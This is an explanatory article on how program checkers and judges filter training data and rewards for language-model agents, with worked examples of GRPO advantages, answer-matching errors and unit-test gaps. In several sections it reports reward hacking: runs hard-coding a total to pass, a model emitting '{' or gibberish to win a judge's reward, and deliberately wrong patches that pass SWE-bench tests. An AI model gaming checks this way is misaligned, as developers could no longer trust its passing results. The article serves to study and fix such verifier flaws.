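# Correctness as a Filter and Curriculum Gate in Training Language-Model Agents

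## How a verifier decides what an agent learns from

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a spreadsheet, over as many steps as the task takes. Developers train agents largely on records of such work, done by the agent itself or by another model. There are far too many records for people to read, so a program checks the results. Developers train the model on work that passes, and either leave out work that fails or use it as a negative example.

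Suppose a folder holds a list of customer refunds and a short Python script that should add them up and write the total to a file. The script crashes because one refund is entered as "1,050.00", and Python cannot convert text containing a comma to a number. The agent must fix the script and report the total, which is 1284.50. In a competent run, the agent lists the folder, runs the script, reads the error message, prints the offending line of data, changes the script to strip commas, runs it again, checks the sum by a second method and reports the total.

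The full record of one attempt is a trajectory: the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results that came back and the final answer. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Marathoner*, who trained an agent for software tasks that take hours, write it as

$$(\tau_0, a_0, o_0, \ldots, \tau_i, a_i, o_i, \ldots, \tau_T, A),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the model's thought in round $i$, $a_i$ its action, $o_i$ the observation that the tool returned, and $A$ the final answer. An attempt sampled from the model under training is a rollout, and each rollout produces one trajectory.

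The verifier is the program or model that returns pass or fail for an attempt. For the refunds task, a few lines of code could run the repaired script in a clean copy of the folder, open the output file and compare its contents with 1284.50. Real tasks are larger but have the same parts. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a task in Terminal-Bench, a standard benchmark of command-line work, as a written instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution. Zhang and colleagues build their verifiers from changes that programmers once made to public code. An attempt must pass both the tests that came with the change and the tests for older features, and a single failed test brings the score to 0.

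Some verifiers compare a final answer with a key, and some execute the agent's work. Others are language models that judge the work, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. In the simplest and most common setting, the verifier outputs one bit, however long the work was. Zhang and colleagues' agent averaged 648 tool calls per task on one benchmark of hard software problems, and a pass-or-fail verdict would reduce a run of that length to a 0 or a 1. A correctness gate is a rule that admits a trajectory or task into training based on that bit. Developers use such gates to choose what a model imitates, reward its attempts and pick its next tasks.

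### Choosing trajectories to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given trajectories token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token $o_t$, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token, given the task $q$ and everything that came before. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the work was any good. Every token is something to copy, so quality control has to come earlier, in the choice of trajectories.

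The usual method is rejection sampling, which means sampling attempts at each task, checking them, and fine-tuning on those that pass. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed an influential early form for language models in *STaR*, inspired by expert iteration, an older reinforcement-learning technique. They gave the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few questions with worked reasoning, then had it write reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. They fine-tuned the original model on the responses whose answers matched the key, and repeated the loop with the improved model until accuracy levelled off.

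Zelikman and colleagues did not check the reasoning. They explicitly assumed that reasoning which ends in a correct answer is better than reasoning which ends in a wrong one. A question that the model never gets right supplies no training data, so the loop eventually stalls. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer as a hint, let it write reasoning that leads there, and added the result to the training set without the hint. With that addition, the model scored 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

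*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) measured how much new material such sampling yields. A model with seven billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics. On average, 53.3 were correct, but those contained only 5.25 distinct lists of equations. Fine-tuning on the distinct solutions raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and keeping the duplicates gave about the same result. Pooling distinct solutions from several models raised accuracy to 49.3%. The number of correct solutions is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them.

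The recipe is the same for agents, but a stronger model (the teacher) often samples the trajectories that the model being trained (the student) learns from. Zhang and colleagues ran Kimi K3 as the teacher on tens of thousands of software tasks and kept only runs with a score of 1, which left 40,820 trajectories for training a student with nine billion parameters. The pipeline in *Terminal-Universe* (2026) applies the same rule to command-line tasks that the agent completes in one session, keeping a trajectory only if all tests pass. The filter keeps wrong work out of the data. Less obviously, Zhang and colleagues point out, a passing run is also evidence that the task is sound, since a strong model solved it.

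### Rewarding attempts

Reinforcement learning can use the failed attempts that rejection sampling discards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a task, the verifier's verdict is the reward, and the update makes rewarded behaviour more probable. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. In that recipe, a correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned 0. A penalty for drifting from the starting model was subtracted from this score. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, covering mathematics and instruction-following that a program can check.

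*Tulu 3* used an older algorithm. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the de facto choice for RLVR now. GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model supplied the scores. A year later the Chinese company DeepSeek combined it with rule-based checks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same task, collects their rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$ and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

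$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

The advantage is the rollout's weight in the update. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model.

Suppose the model tries the refunds task eight times and two attempts pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each pass gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. These values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and -0.54. In general, if a share $p$ of the group passes, each pass gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single success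 among eight rollouts therefore gets +2.65, while each of seven successes gets +0.38.

If all eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 1 and every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from the verdicts, even though the developer had to run eight rollouts. The same happens when all eight fail.

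When the reward depends only on the outcome, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In a passing run, the command that exposed the comma gets +1.73, and so does a pointless command that the agent ran twice. In a run that failed only because the agent saved the total in the wrong folder, the careful inspection gets -0.58, the same as the mistake. Over many groups this partly evens out, because useful commands appear more often in passing runs. The basic argument for rewarding outcomes alone is that, with enough attempts, nobody has to specify which steps were good.

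Zelikman and colleagues show that imitating only the attempts that pass their filter approximates a reinforcement-learning update in which a pass has weight 1 and a failure has weight 0. GRPO also gives failures negative weights, and it adjusts the size of both the positive and negative weights. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, GRPO did better than a version of rejection sampling that drew fresh attempts from the current model, though GRPO also received scores from a reward model that were finer than pass or fail.

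### Choosing tasks

A group with identical verdicts wastes computation, so developers also use the verifier to decide what to train on next. A task's pass rate is the share of a model's rollouts on it that the verifier passes. A curriculum is a rule for which tasks or trajectories a model trains on, in what proportion and in what order. The simplest verifier-based curriculum drops tasks with a pass rate of 0% or 100%, which *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes as routine practice. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, builds this rule into training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a form of DAPO in which a group counts only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

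A pass rate depends on both the task and the model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same problem can be out of reach for one model, useful to a second and exhausted for a third. The estimate also depends on the verifier and the number of rollouts, and small samples can be misleading. If a model solves a task one time in ten, a group of eight rollouts will contain no passes about 43% of the time.

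A pass rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the task may be hard or broken. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business of building training tasks, quote a founder who avoids zero-rate tasks for this reason unless a person has solved them blind. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) supports this caution, reporting that low-quality tasks were much more common among software tasks that no attempt had solved than among those with high solve rates. A filter on pass rate therefore removes some broken tasks along with the hard ones.

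### Why correctness became the default

Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly took its reward from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preferences between answers. Collecting those preferences costs money, and the model being trained can produce answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Checking answers against an answer key or a test suite seemed to avoid both problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, this kind of reward appealed because it takes little compute, needs no human annotation, and was widely assumed to be hard to game.

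The early results were encouraging. In *Tulu 3*, the verifier's reward worked better alone than with a reward model's scores added. *Tulu 3* also reported overoptimization, with average scores across its evaluations usually falling as the model moved further from its starting point. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with no SFT stage and no human-written reasoning, rewarding only correct results and the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power.

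*DeepSeek-R1* remains strong evidence for the plain correctness gate. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers in which it checked its work and tried alternatives, although no reward targeted these habits directly. But a reward can only reinforce behavior that already appears in some rollout. *DeepSeekMath* had found a sign of this limit. Its reinforcement learning made the majority answer over many samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct.

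This confidence has lasted in some places. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents RLVR as free of reward-model error except when wrong solutions pass the check. "Cheap" refers only to running the verifier. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for building a single task, and one founder told them that a grader takes "many many iterations" to secure against reward hacking.

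### How the gate can fail

The verdict may be wrong. A false positive is a wrong attempt that the verifier passes, and a false negative is a correct attempt that it fails. In the refunds task, an agent could leave the bug alone, work out the sum separately and replace the script with one line that writes 1284.50. This would pass, but the script would be useless next month. Another agent could repair the script properly and write "$1,284.50", which would fail if the verifier compares the text character by character. *The Verification Horizon* says a reward from tests is faithful only when a pass corresponds to success at the task's intended purpose, and both cases violate that standard. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting good answers, while test suites err mostly by accepting bad programs.

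Suppose the verifier wrongly passes one of the six failures in the group of eight, a run that hard-coded the total. The group then has three passes, and each gets +1.29. The hard-coded run should have gotten -0.58, and the two correct repairs should have gotten +1.73. If the verifier instead rejects one of the correct repairs, that run gets -0.38, and training makes a correct solution less likely. Under rejection sampling, the hard-coded run would enter the training set as an example to copy, and the rejected repair would be left out.

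A trajectory may also teach little even when the verdict is right. A strong model might guess from the error message alone that a comma caused the crash, make one edit and finish. A student that copies this run learns the edit but not how to inspect the data to work out which edit to make. The run lacks useful structure, meaning behaviour that a learner can reuse on other tasks, such as inspecting before acting, checking a result or recovering from an error.

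Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested this with four teachers. They collected about 8,100 passing trajectories from each teacher on a common set of command-line tasks, then trained the same student models on each collection. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four teachers on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 69.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lowest, at 39.3%. Yet a student with 32 billion parameters reached 15.5% after training on Claude's trajectories and 20.6% after training on DeepSeek's. That is a difference of only four or five tasks on a benchmark of 89, but a student a quarter of the size showed nearly the same gap. No one could have predicted either gap from the results of a correctness gate, because every trajectory had passed.

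## How answer matching rejects correct answers

Most answer checkers do more than compare two strings of text, because that alone would reject correct answers such as "$1,284.50" in the refunds task. A typical checker works in four steps, and a correct answer can fail at any of them. The checker extracts the final answer from the model's text, normalises it by removing differences that should not matter, parses it into a number or formula, and compares the result with a reference answer, or key.

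### From text to verdict

Extraction works only if the model puts its answer where the program searches for it. Prompts for math problems usually include an instruction to put the answer inside a "boxed" command in LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for formulas. If the model ends with a plain sentence instead, the program may find nothing or extract the wrong number. According to Gupta and Joshi, answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

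Normalisation rules can introduce errors as well as fix them. Stripping commas makes 1,284.50 match 1284.50, but also turns the pair of solutions 1,3 into the number 13. Stripping units makes 18.8° match 18.8, but "3 hours" then matches "3 minutes" and still does not match "180 minutes". *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports a much simpler failure: Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library, accepts one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop.

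Parsing fails when the answer uses notation that the parser does not cover, or when the answer is not a formula. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) identified seven classes of correct answers that a checker had rejected. One such answer was k < −5, which describes the same range as the key, (−∞, −5), but has a different structure. Other answers were rejected because they listed the members of a set in a different order or gave "odd" where the key had "any odd number of participants".

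The comparison itself can follow one of three rules. Exact match requires identical text. Numeric tolerance passes an answer $a$ to a key $b$ if

$$|a - b| \le \varepsilon\,|b|$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. Symbolic equivalence uses an algebra program to test whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero. The table applies each rule to five pairs, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$.

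| Key | Answer | Exact match | Numeric tolerance | Symbolic equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 | Fail | Cannot compare | Pass |
| {1, 3} | {3, 1} | Fail | Cannot compare | Pass if parsed as sets |
| π/4 | 45° | Fail | Fail | Pass if the parser converts degrees |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the π/4 case. The required answer was an angle, so both answers are right, but a rule-based checker compares the answer with the key without using the question. The last row is a false positive. Xin tested a checker that tries exact match, then numeric tolerance, then symbolic equivalence, and gave it answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, because a tolerance of 0.01%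 grows with the number. This tolerance may be fine for measurements, but a count that is off by one is still wrong.

### How often correct answers fail

Huang and colleagues took 4,000 problems from four mathematics training sets, sampled answers from several models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each answer as correct or incorrect. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its labels agreed closely with those of two people. They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers of a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, was at least 0.99. Average recall, the share of correct answers that pass, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 across the checkers, so they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average.

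Recall was only 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58 on general science questions, whose answers take more varied forms. Recall in mathematics was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only stronger models solve and whose answers are harder to match. If so, a checker that works well today may reject a larger share of correct answers as models improve.

Xu and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. Out of roughly a million answers, 87,000 is about 9%, which is consistent with the recall that Huang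 and colleagues measured.

The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the key or the answer, followed by formatting and notation. Some cases are debatable, such as 85.71 for a key of 600/7 and 1.3% for a key of 1.27%. Both were counted as correct answers, but many teachers would mark them wrong. The error rate therefore depends on how much rounding a developer accepts.

Xin avoided this problem by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection is an error. Four checker configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites, each tested on the forms it is meant to handle. The two lowest rates came from two settings of Math-Verify, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. The checker that accepted 87.3% made no errors on the pairs it could parse and returned no verdict on the rest. A simple string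 normaliser scored highest, partly because the test left out forms beyond its scope. When Xin tried some of those forms, the normaliser rejected every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for 1/2.

Differences in spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's default setting, partly because half of the rewrites in the test introduced these differences. The setting also rejected 37% of those rewrites and only about 3% of the others, so a few lines of code could remove most of the errors. Xin's rates do not apply directly to training, because real models do not produce every rewrite equally often. In Huang and colleagues' tests on real answers, the same library accepted between 88% and 95% of correct ones.

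### What the rejections do to a training set

The main argument for a strict checker is that it keeps nearly all wrong answers out of the training set. But it also rejects some correct answers because of their form. This matters more than losing a tenth of the correct attempts at random, which a developer could offset by sampling more. Suppose the key is the interval (−∞, −5), and the model solves the problem ten times, writing k < −5 nine times and the interval once. A checker that cannot match the two forms passes one attempt and discards nine, regardless of the quality of their reasoning. Fine-tuning on the attempt that passed makes the interval form more likely in the next round, so the training set drifts towards the format of the key.

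Reinforcement learning creates the same pressure. Gupta and Joshi describe models that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English, and models that boxed their answers to pass Math-Verify. A uniform format is harmless in itself and can be convenient. Developers can prevent many rejections by stating the required format in the prompt.

False rejections matter more when they remove whole problems. If the model never writes its answer in the same form as the key, no attempt passes, and the problem either drops out of the training set or looks harder than it is. Xu and colleagues found 95,000 problems with at least one rejected answer, and for 40,000 of these, at least one rejected answer was correct. Problems whose answer is a single number survive this filter best, while those whose answers contain intervals, sets, units or words become rarer.

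Some developers collect only problems whose answers are easy to check. Xu and colleagues used the same rule-based checker to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, one on 5,000 easy-to-check problems and the other on 5,000 problems whose answers are harder to check. On a test of 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, which a language model graded, the first copy scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%. Half of the test problems came from the same collection as the second training set, so the form of the answers may explain only part of the gap.

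The content of a training set therefore depends on both the model's work and the exact checker. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a dataset is correct report the extractor, the verifier's version, the filtering rule and the known failures. Naming only the library is not enough, because two settings of the same library often disagreed in Xin's audit.

### Asking a language model after a rejection

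Since rule-based checkers rarely pass a wrong answer, a developer can trust their passes and recheck only the rejections. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to do this. It takes the question, the key and the answer, and outputs "True" or "False". The training program calls it only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer, which adds about 6% overhead to training.

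Training with TinyV raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for another base model. Almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from the test with hard-to-check answers, where its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Its average over the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points, but Xu and colleagues graded those tests with a rule-based checker, which may have rejected some of the correct answers that the model had learned to give with TinyV.

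Huang and colleagues tried a similar hybrid in which the second judge was an off-the-shelf reasoning model of the same size. Average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. Training took 25.7% longer, probably in large part because this judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A second judge seems to help most where the rule-based checker performs worst. In general science, where the checker's recall was 0.47, a hybrid with a different judge raised accuracy on a graduate-level test from 41.4% to 45.0%.

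The usual objection to model judges is that they accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

These rates matter most on hard problems, where most attempts are wrong. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are correct, the rule would pass 179 correct answers and no wrong ones. The judge would pass 168 correct answers and 269 wrong ones, so most of the training data would be wrong. Calling the judge only when the rule rejects an answer does not solve this, because the rule rejects every wrong answer and sends all of them to the judge. This hybrid would add at most 21 correct answers to the rule's 179, along with the same 269 wrong ones.

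The best judges in Huang and colleagues' comparison did much better, averaging a precision of 0.90 across the four training sets on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. But testing a judge on a fixed set of answers does not show how reliable it will be when a model trains against it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge of their own, which improved its precision and recall. After about 450 training steps with this judge, the model under training began to collect rewards by answering with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish. The model's best accuracy was 55.6%, barely above that from training with the rule-based checker alone. In general science, training with this judge left the model slightly less accurate than before training.

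Huang and colleagues saw no sign of such exploitation when they trained with xVerify, a judge that outputs a verdict without writing any reasoning. The benefit of using xVerify may be small, though. Gupta and Joshi note that it is far more accurate than Math-Verify, yet using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points. For mathematics with short answers, it makes sense to fix the normalisation rules first. A judge is easier to justify when answers are phrases or quantities that no practical set of rules can cover.

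### Exact match and F1 for search agents

Search agents face this difficulty on almost every task. They answer factual questions by searching the web or an encyclopedia, and their answers are names, dates and short phrases, for which symbolic equivalence is of no use. Developers have mostly used two rewards. Exact match converts both texts to lower case, removes punctuation and gives 1 if the texts are then identical and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, define it as

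$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|G|}, \qquad R = \frac{|G \cap T|}{|T|},$$

where $G$ is the set of words in the agent's answer and $T$ the set of words in the key.

F1 still rejects correct answers in unexpected forms. If the key is "2" and the agent answers "Second", the score is 0. F1 also gives partial credit to wrong answers that share words with the key. If the key is "June 16, 1911" and the agent answers "June 16, 1909", two of the three words match, so $P$ and $R$ are both 2/3 and the wrong date scores 0.67.

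Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared exact match and F1 as rewards on Search-R1, an open-source design for search agents. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter agent trained with exact match matched the reference answer exactly 42.2% of the time, against 39.1% for one trained with F1. The exact-match agent also had the higher F1 score, 0.496 against 0.471. The differences were much smaller with a three-billion-parameter model.

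During training, the score of the agent trained with the F1 reward sometimes collapsed because it answered fewer questions, though the answers it gave were about as accurate as before. The proposed explanation is that a missing answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one, so the agent loses nothing by not answering. This explanation is incomplete, since exact match also gives 0 in both cases and F1 often gives wrong answers partial credit. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward when the agent did not search, and another 0.1 when it did not answer, prevented the collapse and raised the exact-match score to 42.9%. This is slightly better than the result of training with exact match without penalties, so the penalties may account for the lead.

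Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a cheap language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which compared each answer with the key. The resulting agent did substantially better than one trained with F1. On 1,176 answers, the cheap judge agreed with a stronger model from the same family 97.62% of the time. They examined the 28 disagreements and found that the cheap judge was wrong in 15 and the stronger one in 13. Deciding whether two short answers mean the same thing appears to be easy for current models. But the agreement rate does not show how well the judge would resist deliberate exploitation, and the training runs lasted at most 320 steps.

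### When the key is wrong

Better comparison cannot help when the answer key is wrong or incomplete. Wan and colleagues examined a question about where the film *The Beach* was shot, for which the key lists only the island of Koh Phi Phi. The crew also filmed in Phuket and Bangkok, so an agent that names either place is right but fails. If the key is false, every correct attempt fails and only attempts that repeat the error can pass, so rejection sampling would keep only wrong answers to that question.

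Wan and colleagues asked a strong model to find such questions in their training data, along with ambiguous or badly formed ones. It flagged 62% of the pairs from their original sources, all widely used question-answering datasets, and 39% of the pairs from a newer, harder set. These figures cover several kinds of fault and rest on one model's judgement, so they are not rates of false keys. The agent improved after training on the cleaned data, but Wan and colleagues also removed questions that were too easy or too hard at the same stage, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from cleaning.

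Similar faults occur in other fields. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems. They also describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang, who tried to build a set of deliberately wrong labels from answers that had failed a check against the key. Of these answers, 16.4% were correct, because the key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

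## What unit tests and end-state checks miss

Many different programs can solve the same task, so a verifier usually runs the program instead of comparing its text with an answer key. Similarly, an agent using office tools can move a hotel booking to another date through many sequences of actions, so the verifier checks the booking afterwards. This avoids the notation mismatches that cause false rejections in mathematics, but a developer still has to choose what to run or inspect, and errors come from that choice.

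### What a passing test suite certifies

A unit test calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A program $f$ passes a suite of $n$ tests if

$$f(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, n,$$

where $x_i$ is the input to test $i$ and $y_i$ the expected result. A correct program has to give the right result on every input it may meet, and the suite tries only $n$ of them. In the refunds task, an agent might convert the amounts to numbers with this function:

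```python
def to_number(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", "", 1))
```

The function turns "234.50" into 234.5, "1,050.00" into 1050.0 and "12,300.75" into 12300.75, so it passes a suite made of those three tests. But the last argument makes Python remove only the first comma, so a fourth test with "1,050,000.00" would crash it. Without that test, every rollout with this mistake passes.

Larger test suites catch more such mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the EvalPlus project enlarged HumanEval's test suites 80-fold, which lowered language models' measured success by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had per problem. But some programs that fail a larger suite are correct. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a similar set of short problems with about three tests each, and found real bugs in only about half of the programs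 that passed the original tests but failed a set of roughly 105 others.

The same limit applies to database queries, where a common check compares the rows returned by the agent's query with those returned by a reference query. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that two queries can return the same results without being equivalent. If the only refund above 1,000 in a database is 1,050, then a query for refunds above 1,000 and a query for refunds of exactly 1,050 return the same row.

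### How often wrong patches pass

Coding agents mostly train on larger tasks built from real projects. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such tasks. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that programmers of an open-source Python project resolved. The agent reads the issue and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. As in *Marathoner*, the patch must pass both the tests that came with the original fix and the project's older tests. The agent sees none of these tests.

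*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many of these tasks accept a wrong patch. For 49 tasks, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches intended to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches that passed on further inputs and compared their behaviour with that of the reference patch, which the project's own programmers had written. On 11 tasks, or 22.4%, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs, so it depends on the model that writes the patches as well as on the tests.

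The rates also depend on what counts as wrong, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. They fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on inputs that the issue describes. The first version of the audit reported 28.6%, and other papers still cite figures close to that. Rajan lowered that figure after finding that, in three of the 14 flagged tasks, the only patch accepted was the correct fix, which Claude had reproduced while trying to write a wrong one.

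These rates apply when a model tries to get around the tests. For a training set, the more important question is how often ordinary attempts pass with wrong work, so Rajan examined trajectories that the SWE-smith project had used to fine-tune a coding agent and then released. Each trajectory was included because its patch had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches whose text differed from the reference, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on a case that the issue describes.

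A language model reviewed these 169 patches and classified 60 of them as wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. Most of the others differed harmlessly, for example in formatting. One wrong fix loaded only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to load, and another removed a security check from a login service. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and classified 32 more patches as wrong, but no person labelled the patches. The rate is 6.4% if both models must classify a patch as wrong and 10.5% if either one is enough.

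| What the audit counted | Source of the tasks or patches | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that accept a deliberately wrong patch | SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
| Tasks that accept a deliberately wrong patch | SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% on average |
| Tasks that accept a deliberately wrong patch | R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks | 2 to 4 of 16 |
| Tasks that accept a deliberately wrong patch | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 23 of 100 |
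| Ordinary passing patches judged wrong | SWE-smith training data | 60 of 873 (6.9%) |
| Ordinary passing patches judged wrong | R2E-Gym training data | 26 of 485 (5.4%) |
| Ordinary passing patches judged wrong | Open-SWE-Traces training data | 9 of 384 (2.3%) |
| Ordinary passing patches judged wrong | Leaderboard of DeepSWE, another benchmark | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) |

The result for SWE-bench Pro V2 is discouraging, because its makers had just spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Wrong work was much rarer among ordinary passing patches, but these counts are uncertain. In TestJack, another audit Rajan cites, new tests written for each passing run refuted 43.5% of the runs checked on DeepSWE, nearly fifty times Rajan's own figure of 0.9%. The two audits used different models and runs, and Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it failed on a stated requirement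 and all three model reviews judged it wrong.

Neither audit covers patches that behave correctly but that maintainers would refuse to merge, perhaps because the code is hard to read or duplicates existing code. Behavioural tests cannot detect these faults.

### Tests that reject correct patches

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the benchmark's tests reject too much correct work. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model struggled with. But the audit found about 82 flawed tasks, so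 at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests check features that the description leaves out. One such task comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

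OpenAI's other reason was contamination: models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or details of the task description for some tasks. This makes the narrow tests more misleading, because a model that can reproduce the original patch can also supply the unstated function name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning drew on memorised information that the required parameter had appeared in a later release of the software. A correctness gate built on such tasks would favour recall over problem-solving.

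OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to Rajan, OpenAI later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

Adding tests to keep out wrong patches can also cause more correct patches to be rejected, because a patch has to pass every test. Suppose each test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct patch. Three tests would reject it about 3% of the time, and 100 tests about 63%.

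Tests written by language models can be far less reliable than that. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Rajan also cites SWEPatchTest, a benchmark of model-written test suites, in which only 9.21% of suites both accepted correct patches and rejected wrong ones.

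Running each new test on the reference patch is an easy way to catch these defects. The developer should also run it on the wrong patch it is meant to block. In one experiment, a model judge rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The method works much better with both checks in place. A wider search of the SWE-smith data brought Rajan's total number of wrong fixes to 324. For 290 of them, Rajan produced tests that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails.

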